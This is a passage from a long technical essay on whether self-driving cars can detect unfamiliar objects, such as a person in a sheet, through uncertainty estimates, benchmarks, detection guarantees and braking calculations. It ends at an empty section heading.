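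The comparison is imperfect because the methods did not all use the same underlying network, and the networks are now old. Still, it is direct evidence against the premise in its original form, because the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty barely rose for unfamiliar objects, or rose just as much for familiar ones. The detector that did best in 2021 was trained to give undecided answers on photographs of other kinds of object. A car could use such a detector to trigger caution, but the detector's score would measure resemblance to those photographs more than the limits of what the driving network has learned.

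#### Laser scans

On laser data, the ensemble had the best average precision of the five baselines, at 5.17%. That is low, but random scores would get well under 0.1% because unfamiliar points are so rare. Even so, the ensemble would raise too many false alarms to be usable. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists its false-positive rate on the validation scans as 37.34%. At the threshold used for that figure, a typical scan would have about 37,000 false alarms and 42 correct ones.

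Nekrasov and colleagues found that the networks often gave an unfamiliar object a familiar label with high confidence. In one scan, a chair on the road was labelled "other vehicle". This mistake might do no harm, since a planner would also avoid a vehicle, but it means the novelty score stays low.

All five baselines came from camera research. Researchers have since designed methods for laser data, and *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) describes one with results comparable to or better than the ensemble's. The low baseline scores therefore show how poorly the camera methods transferred to laser data and should not be treated as the limit of what is possible with a laser scanner.

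### What staged and pasted-in objects leave untested

Pasting objects into photographs is an easy way to make training images with exact labels, but Mu and colleagues argue that it teaches detectors to rely on unusual texture. Such a detector may miss a traffic cone in the middle of a lane because the cone's texture is familiar. To avoid this, they made more than 6,000 training images by moving objects such as bins from the background of a street photograph onto the road. Their detector then had the best average precision on the anomaly track. It did worse on the small, isolated objects in Lost and Found, which they attribute to its reliance on the layout of the scene.

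Staged objects are real, but researchers have to place them safely. Nekrasov and colleagues used a quiet, low-speed road, with a spotter at each end to warn of traffic. Only two of their 70 sequences with unfamiliar objects show things they came across in ordinary driving. They chose objects clearly outside the training classes, most of them under a metre tall. The baselines analysed each scan separately. Nothing in this evaluation resembles a rippling, human-sized shape whose movement is an important clue. The scoring also stops at 50 metres, so the white shape at 45 metres would only just be included.

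Every image in the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly track contains at least one unfamiliar object, so the track cannot show how often a detector would raise an alarm during an hour of ordinary driving. Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark cannot certify a system as fit for the road.

#### People in the tests

SegmentMeIfYouCan and STU both treat people as familiar objects. In SegmentMeIfYouCan, Chan and colleagues define an anomaly as an object that fits none of the classes in Cityscapes, a standard collection of labelled street photographs. People are one of those classes, however they look. A high novelty score for a person in a sheet would therefore normally be counted as a false positive, unless the annotators had excluded the case as ambiguous.

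The original Lost and Found collection labelled children as anomalies but not other people. Chan and colleagues treated this as an inconsistency and left images with humans labelled as obstacles out of their version. Their decision makes sense for a test of new categories, but it means that a score of 96% does not measure how well a method recognises people in costumes as unfamiliar.

PeSOTIF, a collection of 1,126 images of difficult traffic scenes, is more relevant to this problem. Its images come from accident videos, existing datasets and its designers' own experiments. One part includes known types of road user with an unusual appearance or posture, such as people lying on the ground. Experienced drivers labelled 2,555 objects as hard to recognise and 2,778 as normal.

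The designers ran an ensemble of five detectors and calculated the entropy for each object, adding a penalty if some detectors missed it. At their preferred threshold, the software warned about 90.0% of the objects that needed a warning, and 10.8% of its warnings were unnecessary. A slightly higher threshold reduced the share of unnecessary warnings to 9.4%, but the software then warned about only 53.7% of the objects that needed a warning. In the part of the test data with unusual objects and road users, it warned about 96.5% of them at the preferred threshold. The software ran fast enough in a real driving system, processing about 30 images a second with all five detectors.

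These results support the premise better than the SegmentMeIfYouCan results do, but they have limits. The designers chose the threshold using the same images, and their entropy measure does not distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The results also group people with animals and fallen objects. Entropy cannot be calculated for an object that all five detectors miss, and the ensemble's average recall across the collection was only 0.287.

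The designers also report that detectors can confuse street cleaners with traffic cones because the cleaners' uniforms have similar colours and stripes. This is more likely when a cleaner stoops or sits on the ground. A planner that received the label "traffic cone" would leave less room for sudden movement than for a person.

### A guarantee for detecting new categories

On the road, developers have to set the threshold without labelled examples of every unfamiliar object. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, found a way to do this that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Dietterich is one of the co-authors. They call members of new categories "aliens", and their method needs two collections of data:

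- a clean collection that contains only known categories
- a mixed, unlabelled collection in which a known fraction α of the items are aliens.

A car company could obtain the mixed collection by recording ordinary driving. An anomaly detector gives every item a score. For any score x, let F(x) be the fraction of a group that scores x or less. The mixed collection combines known items and aliens, so simple algebra gives the figure for the aliens alone:

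F_alien(x) = [F_mixed(x) − (1 − α) × F_clean(x)] / α

Suppose 10% of the mixed items are aliens, and 80% of the clean items and 72.5% of the mixed items score at or below some value. The formula gives (0.725 − 0.9 × 0.80) / 0.1 = 0.05, so 5% of the aliens score at or below that value. Flagging every item above it catches the other 95% without any labelled aliens, but also raises a false alarm for 20% of the known items. The detection rate holds even with a poor anomaly detector, but there are more false alarms.

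With limited data the fractions are only estimates. Liu and colleagues proved how many items each collection needs:

n > ½ ln[2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))] × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

Here δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and ε is the margin allowed for estimation error. If engineers set the threshold for 99% detection, with ε at 4 percentage points and δ at 5%, they get a guarantee of 95% detection. Each collection needs about 493,000 items if 10% of them are aliens, 54 million if 1% are, and about 546 billion if one in 10,000 is. The method needs fewer items in practice than the formula requires, but the number still grows steeply as aliens become rarer, and they are rare on most streets.

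The guarantee also rests on these assumptions:

- Future aliens come from the same source, in the same proportions to one another, as those in the mixed collection.
- The engineers know α or an upper limit for it. In the experiments, overestimating α by up to one percentage point raised the false-positive rate by between 1 and 34 percentage points.
- If they use an upper limit, aliens must also tend to score higher than known items.

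Dietterich told Creighton that the method could find 99% of new objects with high probability. That is correct under the assumptions, but the figure is an average, like the guarantee from conformal prediction, so the method could miss every alien of a rare kind. The person in the sheet is a further difficulty, because the guarantee concerns new categories and "pedestrian" is a known one. Liu and colleagues say the method does not suit situations where an adversary chooses the aliens.

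### When detection cannot be learned

Liu and colleagues rely on a mixed collection that already contains aliens, or objects from unfamiliar classes. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) studies the harder case in which those classes are unknown during training. It uses the usual standard of success in learning theory, that with enough data an algorithm should very probably come close to the best possible result. Fang identifies a condition that any successful method must meet and proves that in some settings no algorithm can succeed.

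Recognising unfamiliar objects is difficult partly because they can look like familiar ones. If a person in a sheet and a loose cloth can produce the same image, no rule based on that image can classify the person as familiar and the cloth as unfamiliar.

Fang also shows that some conditions behind the impossibility results may not hold in practice, and sets out when detection can be learned in several practical settings. The theorems therefore rule out a detector that works for any kind of unfamiliar object, but not a useful detector for roads.

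Dietterich concluded more broadly that nobody can prove safety in an open world, in an online discussion with the researcher David Manheim, who had argued for a narrow safety guarantee for self-driving cars. Traditional safety engineering works from the failure probabilities of parts such as brakes. Dietterich argued that extending it to perception would require software that accurately measures its own uncertainty. He thinks nobody can guarantee that a network's features will separate unknown things from known ones. Prediction has the same problem, since companies keep selling new personal vehicles whose riders move in ways that are hard to forecast.

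Manheim agreed with that general claim but was defending a narrower goal, a car that does not cause accidents. Manheim compared this to software security, where it is useful to prove that code resists known technical attacks even though a criminal might still trick an employee into revealing a password. Dietterich then suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions" and proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. Manheim liked this and renamed the original article to match.

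The two positions are compatible. An engineer might prove that a car will not hit anything whose position and possible movements its perception software reports correctly. Such a proof would be valuable for ordinary traffic, but it assumes correct perception, which is in doubt for the white shape.

### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that using a classifier's uncertainty or features to detect unfamiliar inputs has a more basic problem than a lack of guarantees, because neither shows whether an input came from a different source than the training data. The uncertainty shows whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose, and the features show whether the input looks unusual in the respects that matter for telling the known classes apart.

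Researchers trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped almost completely. A novelty score based on Mahalanobis distance was higher for a dog than for a familiar image only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers also tested 14 models trained on ImageNet. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, the common confidence scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

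The argument applies directly to epistemic uncertainty. With unlimited data about the known classes, this uncertainty would fall to zero, even though unfamiliar objects would still exist. In a small experiment with three classes, Li and colleagues found that a Bayesian approximation got worse at detecting unfamiliar images as they added training data from the known classes, until it was hardly better than an ordinary network.

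Adding a class for "anything else" can help a network recognise some unfamiliar objects but not others. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish keyboards, porcupines and "other", using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters or mice. They mention autonomous driving as a case where adding such a class is unrealistic, because the unfamiliar objects differ each time. Performance improved slowly as networks got larger. Even for the largest network they tested, which was trained on images from across the internet, any score based on its features would have an error of more than 5% on a difficult test.

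The high scores on Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan are the best reply to Li and colleagues' objection. A detector that measures something slightly different from unfamiliarity can still be useful if the two usually coincide, as they evidently do for a sleigh or a stuffed toy on the road. Li and colleagues accept that these methods sometimes get reasonable results and that training on many classes generally helps. Their objection is strongest for objects that share features with a familiar class, as a person in a sheet might.

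They also distinguish two goals, both of which apply to the white shape. The car needs to detect that a loose cloth is new to it, but should ideally still recognise a person in a sheet. Pursuing the first goal can harm the second. When Li and colleagues trained a small network to be uncertain about a collection of outside images, its accuracy on altered pictures of known classes fell by more than 10%. Training a car's network to treat all odd-looking things as unfamiliar might therefore make it worse at recognising people in costume.

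### A wheelchair user who moves backwards

Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, has described testing simulated driving models with a wheelchair user who moves backwards. The models hit the wheelchair user, and after more training they hit her again with greater confidence.

This is a first-hand anecdote, not a controlled experiment. Other researchers would need the models, the simulated scenes and the number of runs to reproduce the error or estimate how common it is. It is also unclear whether the fault lay in perception, prediction or planning, and "confidence" does not necessarily mean low epistemic uncertainty. The anecdote is reasonable evidence that such a failure can happen, but not that cars now on the road would behave the same way.

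The reported effect of training is nevertheless plausible. If nearly all the wheelchair users in the training data travel in the direction they face, more recordings will strengthen that pattern. The prediction module would then forecast, with growing confidence, that a person facing the kerb is about to leave the road, even when she is moving backwards, further into it.

A novelty score for a single image would probably not help, because the person and the wheelchair may both look familiar. Only the combination of the way she faces and the way she moves is unusual. The car could instead compare its forecast with her actual movement over the next few frames and treat a growing mismatch as a warning. At 50 km/h, the car would travel almost 14 metres for every second this took.

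## Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

The wheelchair user who moved backwards may have looked familiar to the driving models, but the models still hit her. It is also common for something harmless, such as a mural or a stray balloon, to be new to a network. The third premise is that software can link a measure of the car's epistemic uncertainty to possible harm. A novelty score alone cannot do this, because the planner also needs an estimate of what would happen if the car hit the object or swerved to avoid it.

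### Novelty and harm as separate questions

| | Little harm if the car hits it | Serious harm if the car hits it |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Plastic bag | Pedestrian in ordinary clothes |
| **Unfamiliar** | Loose cloth | Person in a sheet |

A novelty score separates familiar objects from unfamiliar ones (the rows of this table), but the decision to brake depends mainly on the danger (the columns). A car that slows whenever the score is high will slow for the cloth as well as the person in the sheet.

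*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) sorts whole traffic scenarios in a similar way. Its "anomalous" scenarios are missing from the training data and have a high potential for collision, while its "novel" ones are missing but add no collision risk. "Risky" scenarios appeared in the training data but can still end in a crash.

*Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) focuses on harm instead. It treats abnormal driving that leads to no hazard as of little interest, and labels simulated drives by whether the vehicle crashed or left the road. These few outcomes are easier to list than anomalies, which can take a new form every time. But the drives are labelled after they end, while a car 45 metres from the white shape has to estimate the outcome in advance.

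The cases in the "little harm" column still carry some risk. Swerving around a cloth could take the car into the path of a cyclist, and light debris can do damage. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces Waymo's account of a car that was damaged when it hit cardboard at a junction, with no reported injuries.

It also matters whose harm the software estimates. In October 2016 Waymo filed a patent application (Ferguson, Wendel and colleagues) for software that decides whether an object in the road is "drivable". The software first removes vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians from its list of objects. If the car could drive over a remaining object in its path without being damaged, the software classifies the object as drivable and the car keeps to its path. If the detector had not labelled the person in the sheet as a pedestrian, that person would stay on the list, and the software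 would assess them using damage to the car, which is the wrong measure of harm to a person. A patent application does not show what Waymo's cars do.

### The utility pole with a "low damage score"

On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona. The car was travelling at 8 mph (13 km/h), and the poles stood level with the road, with yellow stripes marking the path for vehicles (Wessling, 2024, *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole*). Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the software in all 672 of its driverless vehicles.

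The Drive's *Waymo recalls robotaxis to give telephone poles a higher damage score* (2024) reports that the update raised the damage score for telephone poles. Hope's *Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Recalled After Driving Into Pole* (2024) cites The Verge for the claim that Waymo was correcting an error that had given the pole a low damage score.

Waymo's own account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), a form it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. The form does mention a "low damage score", but as one of four conditions that all had to hold for a collision to be possible:

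1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system assigned the pole a low damage score.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example while the car was pulling over.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would react to and avoid.

The form does not define the score or explain why it was low, and it lists the cause of the defect as "NR" (not reported). Waymo describes the remedy as a software update to improve the response to poles and similar permanent objects, and map changes that add the missing hard edges. It does not list a higher score as part of the remedy.

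The filing therefore shows that Waymo's perception system estimated some kind of damage and that a low estimate contributed to the crash risk. It does not show whether the software recognised the object as a pole. Utility poles are common, so unfamiliarity is an unlikely explanation, and a novelty alarm would probably not have gone off.

### Cues that could separate a person from a cloth

To distinguish a person in a sheet from a loose cloth, the software needs evidence it can use without first identifying the object. The suggestions below are based on physics and common sense, not on tests with people in sheets.

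| Cue | What would suggest a person | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Solid volume in laser returns | A core that keeps its shape while the surface ripples | The laser mostly measures the outside of the fabric, and wind can fill an empty sheet |
| Contact with the ground | Feet, or steady support at road level | The sheet may hide the feet, and a loose cloth can drag along the road |
| Movement | A regular stepping rhythm, or progress against the wind | A person standing still has no gait, and wind can carry cloth at walking pace |
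| Heat | A warm patch of human size | Loose fabric can mask body heat, sunlight warms cloth, and the car needs a thermal camera |
| Context | Halloween, or other people in costume nearby | People wear sheets on other days, and washing can blow away on Halloween too |

At 45 metres, a laser scanner with a beam every 0.2 degrees would place its points about 16 centimetres apart. A shape 60 centimetres wide and 1.7 metres tall would receive roughly 40 points per scan, which is enough to measure its height but not to show much about what is underneath.

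Some research has used movement to judge whether an object is dangerous. *Autonomous driving challenge* (2016) compares an empty plastic container with a gas cylinder, which a classifier could confuse in a photograph but which bounce differently. It simulates these movements and proposes using a recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, to classify objects from them as "safe to pass over" or "must avoid". This suits objects that move only when something pushes them, but a person can stand still and then step sideways. Observing movement also takes time, during which the car keeps getting closer.

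Context changes the starting odds that an object is a person. Suppose that on an ordinary day one in 20 upright white shapes is a person, and the car then detects a movement that is four times as likely from a person as from a cloth. The odds rise from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of about 17%. If the starting odds on Halloween evening are even, the same movement raises the probability to 80%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the date may matter less to the decision to slow down, because even a 17% chance of a person is far too high for the car to continue at full speed.

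The cues also tend to fail together, because one sheet can hide the feet, block the laser and mask body heat. Suppose each sign is twice as likely to be missing when the object is just a cloth as when it is a person. Software that treated the signs as independent would multiply the three factors of two and cut the probability of a person from 50% to 11%. If the same sheet hides all three signs, the evidence may amount to only one factor of two, which leaves the probability at 33%. A visible foot is therefore much stronger evidence for a person than a missing foot is against one.

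### Detecting obstacles without classes

A car can avoid an object without identifying it, and class labels can be a poor guide to which objects to avoid. In *Natural Adversaries* (2024), open-source driving software misclassified some roadside bins as vehicles or pedestrians and ignored a rubbish bag, a shopping trolley and a warning stand.

*Safe Perception* (2022) describes a check that uses laser measurements instead of class labels. The check treats everything as an obstacle unless the car can pass over or under it, as with speed bumps and bridges. A laser point probably belongs to an obstacle if it is well above the road surface or the height rises steeply there, unless it is high enough for the car to drive under. The white shape would count as an obstacle whatever it was made of. Points nearer the ground are harder to classify, because roads slope and a small object can still be dangerous.

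Occupancy prediction applies a similar idea to the whole space around the car. The software divides that space into small cubes (voxels), estimates whether each is occupied, and usually assigns it a class. If each voxel were 20 centimetres wide, the white shape would fill nearly 80. The planner can avoid occupied voxels even if their class is wrong or missing. Researchers are trying to make these systems less dependent on their training data. *LOC* (2025) is designed to predict known classes and identify unknown ones, while *OccAny* (2026) predicts occupancy from camera images of places outside its training data.

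The class attached to a voxel can still be badly wrong. In *ProOOD*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) show an earlier method confidently labelling clothing as a bicyclist. They attribute such errors partly to rare classes, which make up less than 2% of the samples in a common dataset. A network learns these classes poorly and tends to assign unfamiliar objects to them. Their method stores typical features for each class and scores a voxel's novelty by how well it matches them. This raised a combined measure of precision and recall by 19.34 points on one test.

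A car that mistook clothing for a bicyclist would at least be cautious, but one that mistook a person in a sheet for clothing might not be, unless its planner avoided the occupied voxels anyway. Class-free detection is useful for this reason, but it is not enough to establish the third premise. A cloth and a person both occupy space, and occupancy alone does not indicate which would be worse to hit.

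### Forecasting an object with no class

Even when a car knows where an object is, it still has to predict where the object will be in two seconds. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) explains that prediction modules typically use only an object's most likely class, which causes errors when, for example, a bicycle looks like a motorcycle. One system improved its forecasts by using the probabilities of all the classes, but this helps less when the object belongs to none of them. Before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, its changing labels for her repeatedly disrupted its forecast of her path.

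The planner can allow for several kinds of movement at once. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) forecasts an object's position under each of a list of hypotheses, such as different moments at which it might come loose. It averages the positions, finds the distance d from that average to the farthest one, and draws a circle around the average with radius

r + d

where r is the radius of the object itself.

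Suppose the white shape has a radius of 0.5 metres. If it is a cloth, the wind will carry it 4 metres to the left in two seconds. If it is a person, they may walk 3 metres to the right. The average position is 0.5 metres to the left, d is 3.5 metres, and the circle has a radius of 4 metres, which covers most of a residential street. If the software predicts only the cloth's path, d is zero and the circle shrinks to a radius of 0.5 metres, centred 4 metres to the left of where the person is standing.

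*Predictive Semantic Safety* acknowledges that the circle does not account for hypotheses missing from the list. In this example, the circle contains a person who stands still but not one who runs to the right.

### Treating every unknown object as a person

A simple way to avoid judging harm case by case is to treat every unknown object as a person. The argument for this rests on how unequal the two possible mistakes are. Let p be the probability that the object is a person, H the harm of hitting a person and C the cost of slowing unnecessarily. If slowing would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when

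p × H > C, or p > C/H

If hitting a person is 100,000 times as bad as slowing for a cloth, the car should slow whenever the probability that the object is a person is above 1 in 100,000. An upright, human-sized shape in the lane easily passes that threshold, so the car would not have to wait for better evidence from heat or gait.

The rule applies only to objects that the software flags as unknown. To cover confident errors as well, it would have to apply to any object large enough to hide a person, whatever its label.

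A blanket rule can also stop a car from making progress. In *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a mild version of such a rule in the CARLA driving simulator. The software treated unknown objects as obstacles, but not as people who might start walking. On a roughly 110-metre route with no unknown objects, its successful trips took an average of 42.5 seconds. With two unknown objects, they took 55.4 seconds, compared with 45.4 for a car that could use a more capable model to identify the objects. At a crossroads with an unfamiliar doghouse and an unfamiliar moving vehicle, the cautious version failed every time because it had ruled out too many paths. *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) raises a similar objection to robots that use general knowledge to list everything that might be hazardous, since they often detour around things that pose no threat to them.

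Predicting an unfamiliar object's motion as if it were a person isn't always the most cautious choice, because a frightened deer or a rolling barrel can cross a lane faster than most pedestrians. A rule that treats unfamiliar objects as people also has to specify how the car should respond. If the car swerved into oncoming traffic to avoid what might be only a piece of cloth, it could kill someone.

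These objections support a narrower rule. The car would slow, without swerving, for any object that is in or near its path and big enough to be or hide a person, including a child. It could drop the precaution once it had positive evidence that the object was harmless.

### Asking a slower system for a second opinion

Some of that evidence might come from software that reasons about the scene but is too slow to drive the car. Tech Brew quotes Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless vehicle company May Mobility, on a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. He thinks general vision software handles things that merely look odd fairly well, but that situations requiring reasoning about human behaviour are harder. Several research groups have therefore paired fast driving software with software that reasons more slowly.

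#### A commonsense layer tested on unseen animals

In January 2026 Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, described a layer of logical rules that infers hidden obstacles from other drivers' behaviour. It works in four steps:

1. An evidential network produces an overhead map of the scene and an epistemic uncertainty value for each pixel.
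2. If the uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold, the software calls the rules.
3. The rules check whether at least two vehicles have changed lanes in the same area within a 20-second window.
4. If no junction or known obstacle explains this, the software adds an obstacle to the map.

The test used simulated animals that were absent from the training data. The network alone detected none of them. Adding the rules raised recall to 0.29 in one simulated town and 0.33 in another, with no false alarms. Only about 6 or 7% of the frames contained an animal, so these rates are based on few cases.

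Kimbrell and colleagues attribute the misses to the uncertainty measure, which did not always trigger the rules when they were needed. In a separate test with stopped vehicles, the rules ran continuously and identified the obstruction in every frame. But that test was easy, because every frame had an obstruction and other cars were always changing lanes to avoid it.

The approach estimates danger without identifying the object, but it would not help with the white shape on an empty street. Drivers may also steer around a harmless cloth. Kimbrell and colleagues give no figures for how long the reasoning takes.

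#### A cloud model for decisions that matter

SIGMA, a system Chen and colleagues presented in October 2026, has a small model in the car and a larger one in a data centre. It calls the larger model only if its answer seems likely to improve the car's plan.

A detection with confidence below 0.8 counts as possibly unknown. At that setting, the local model flagged 61% of unknown objects in the final test and correctly accepted 89% of known ones. The software then generates several plausible versions of the scene, plans a path through each and compares its cost with that of the original cautious plan:

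expected planning gain = average of (cautious cost − new cost) / cautious cost

If the cautious plan has a penalty score of 100 and the new plans average 60, the expected gain is 0.4. The software reduces this gain to account for cloud use and the expected delay. It sends the request only if the result is high enough and the reply should arrive before the car reaches the obstacle. The car's own planner stays in control throughout.

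On a simulated route with four unknown objects, SIGMA called the cloud twice and finished in 22.4 seconds. A version that called the cloud at fixed intervals made four calls and took 24.1 seconds, and a version with no cloud took 25.9. At the crossroads, SIGMA took 17.3 seconds and the fixed-interval version took 23.4.

These results support asking for help selectively, but they do not show that the system can judge harm. In Chen and colleagues' formula, the versions of the scene differ in where the objects are, not in what they are. The planning cost covers deviation from the route and the effort and smoothness of the controls, but has no term for injury. If moving the white shape slightly would not change the plan, SIGMA might never request help determining whether it is a person.

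The cloud model had also trained on all 49 object categories, including those withheld from the local model, so none of those categories were new to it. Chen and colleagues do not report a measured cloud delay. Their main route had a target speed of 6 m/s, whereas the car in the running example would reach the white shape in 3.2 seconds if it did not slow down.

#### Vision-language models as judges of hazard

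A vision-language model running inside the car avoids the delay of a remote connection. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) tested one that checks the scene once or twice a second and can trigger a safe fallback. Each check took about 0.49 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in that time.

The model detected 51 of 66 hazards (77.3% recall) in clips from British hazard perception tests. It also raised 84 false alarms, so its precision was only 37.8%. Compressing the model further saved about 0.05 seconds but cut recall to 10.6%. Runwal and colleagues set targets of 90% recall and 80% precision, and warn that the observer must not be the only safety layer until it meets the recall target. They count the precision target as met, but they measured that precision on still photographs of road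 damage, using the more compressed version that they rule out for video.

Recognising that a scene contains a hazard is also easier than judging how serious the hazard is. In *BD-HazardVLM*, Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on 500 images of roads in Bangladesh. The models were right about whether a hazard was present in 88.0 to 89.2% of images, but answering "yes" every time would have scored 89.0%. The model that judged severity most accurately overall, at 61.2%, identified none of the 58 high-severity cases. Larger models may do better. A single student made the initial judgement for each image before two reviewers checked it.

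Poor images make such judgements unstable. Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a sentence. The hazard score was CLIP's highest score for sentences such as "a pedestrian crossing the road", minus its highest score for sentences such as "a clear lane ahead". Richards degraded 2,000 road images in seven ways. Motion blur changed the verdict in 24.2% of cases, usually from hazardous to safe. Covering part of the image changed it in 17.8%, usually from safe to hazardous. The experiment did not check whether the original verdicts were right, but a planner that relied on this score could speed up or brake because the image was blurred or partly covered, even though nothing on the road had changed.

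## Slowing down: how uncertainty becomes a speed

The planner has to choose a speed, no matter how unsteady its estimate of a hazard is. The fourth premise is that slowing is a good response, with a tolerable number of false alarms. Whether slowing is a good response depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and on how much more information the car can gather about an object before it is too late to stop.

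### The probability at which a car should brake

Suppose the car has a single chance to choose between braking and carrying on. Let p be the probability that the white shape is a person, L the cost of hitting someone and C the cost of braking for nothing. Carrying on has an expected cost of p × L, and braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. The car should therefore brake when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C/(C + L)

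The earlier rule for unknown objects, p > C/H, also counted C against slowing when a person was present. The difference is negligible if hitting someone is far worse than braking needlessly. If L is 10,000 times C, the threshold is 1 in 10,001, or about 1 in 10,000.

The ratio is a value judgement, but a ratio ten times higher or lower would lead to the same decision about the white shape. Even the four networks that each gave 98% for "cloth" left 2% for "person", about 200 times the threshold. A planner that applied the rule to those figures would brake, while one that received only the label "cloth" would not. Passing small probabilities to the planner therefore protects against some confident errors that a measure of disagreement between networks would miss.

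The rule doesn't protect against all of them, because a network might give "cloth" a probability of 99.999%. It also needs probabilities that are accurate down to 1 in 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 objects with a certain score are people, engineers would need about 30,000 labelled examples with that score and no person among them. Few companies are likely to have that many examples of upright, rippling white shapes.

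### Why a second look changes the calculation

In a single decision, only the networks' average probability for "person" matters, not whether they agree. If network i gives a probability pᵢ, the expected loss from carrying on is pᵢ × L, and averaging this over the networks gives L times their average probability. Four networks at 50% and a split of 95%, 95%, 5% and 5% both give 0.5 × L, so the decision is the same.

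This works because the planner averages costs rather than actions. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* that averaging actions can be disastrous. If there is an obstacle in the middle of the road, a steering network may be equally likely to steer left or right, and the average of those two steering angles points straight at the obstacle.

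Disagreement starts to matter when the car can look again before committing to an action. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) illustrates this with two coins that have the same chance of heads on one toss but differ over several. Suppose one coin is fair and the other is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. The chance of ten heads in a row is about 1 in 1,000 for the fair coin and 1 in 2 for the other. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) shows that in several problems involving a series of decisions, predictions have to capture how the cases depend on one another, as well as being accurate for each case.

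Successive camera images can resemble tosses of the second coin. Suppose a detector misses one in ten people in sheets. If its misses were independent between images, it would miss a person three times in a row once in 1,000 cases. But if the network fails on certain sheets, it will miss the same person every time, and the chance of three misses in a row stays at 1 in 10. After several misses, software that counted each image as independent evidence would badly underestimate the probability that a person is there.

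If two networks give a 95% probability that someone is under the white shape and two give 5%, the pairs imply different forecasts for the next second. A person underneath may step against the wind, while cloth alone may collapse. Either event would favour one pair, and the software could then give that pair more weight. If all four networks give 50%, the software has no such difference to test and has to wait for a better view.

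In both cases, slowing gives the car more time to gather evidence. The extra time is useful only if that evidence could change what the car does. Chen and colleagues use the same test to decide whether to call their cloud model.

A rough calculation shows when a second look is worthwhile. Let the probability of a person be 5%, and set C at 1 and L at 10,000. Stopping at once has an expected cost of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. Suppose the car slows down and watches instead, which costs 0.1 if the shape is a cloth. Watching identifies four cloths out of five, and the car stops for the fifth. The expected cost is then

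0.95 × (0.1 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.285

On these figures, the expected loss from watching is less than a third of that from stopping. But the car might also mistake a person for a cloth. If it does so with probability e, the expected loss from watching rises by 0.05 × e × 10,000, or 500e. Watching is therefore better only if e is below about 0.0013, meaning that the car makes this mistake for fewer than about 1 person in 750.

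### How long the car can watch the white shape

The time available for watching depends on how far the car travels while stopping:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

At 13.9 m/s, the car covers 6.9 metres in the half-second before its brakes act. Comfortable braking takes 32.2 metres more, for a total of about 39 metres. Hard braking takes 13.8 metres, for a total of about 21. If the car starts to brake comfortably as soon as it detects the shape, it stops about 6 metres short of the shape. It can wait only 0.4 seconds before comfortable braking is no longer enough to stop in time.

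At a constant 50 km/h, the car needs 20.7 metres for a hard stop. That leaves 24.3 metres, or about 1.7 seconds, to observe the shape. If the car decides to brake half a second too late, it will hit the shape at about 35 km/h.

Now suppose the car begins to slow comfortably to 30 km/h (8.3 m/s) as soon as it detects the shape:

1. It travels 6.9 metres in the 0.5 seconds before the brakes act.
2. Slowing to 30 km/h takes 1.9 seconds and 20.6 metres.
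3. A hard stop from 30 km/h takes 9.1 metres, including the half-second delay, so the car keeps that distance in reserve.
4. This leaves 45 − 6.9 − 20.6 − 9.1 = 8.4 metres, which takes 1.0 second at 30 km/h.

The car can now watch the shape for 0.5 + 1.9 + 1.0 = 3.4 seconds, twice as long as before, and gets a closer view. By the earlier estimate, a laser scanner places about 40 points on the shape at 45 metres. It would place roughly 200 at 21 metres, where a car at constant speed must decide, and about 1,000 at 9 metres, where the slower car must decide. If the shape turns out to be a cloth and the car accelerates back to 50 km/h at 2 m/s², slowing down will have added about 1.3 seconds to the trip.

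Slowing early helps even more on a wet road. If hard braking gives only 4 m/s², the car can observe the shape for 1.0 second at constant speed and 2.9 seconds if it slows first. All these figures assume that the shape stays still and that stopping right at its edge is acceptable. A real planner would need a larger margin, particularly for a person who might walk towards the car.

### Planners that respond to uncertainty

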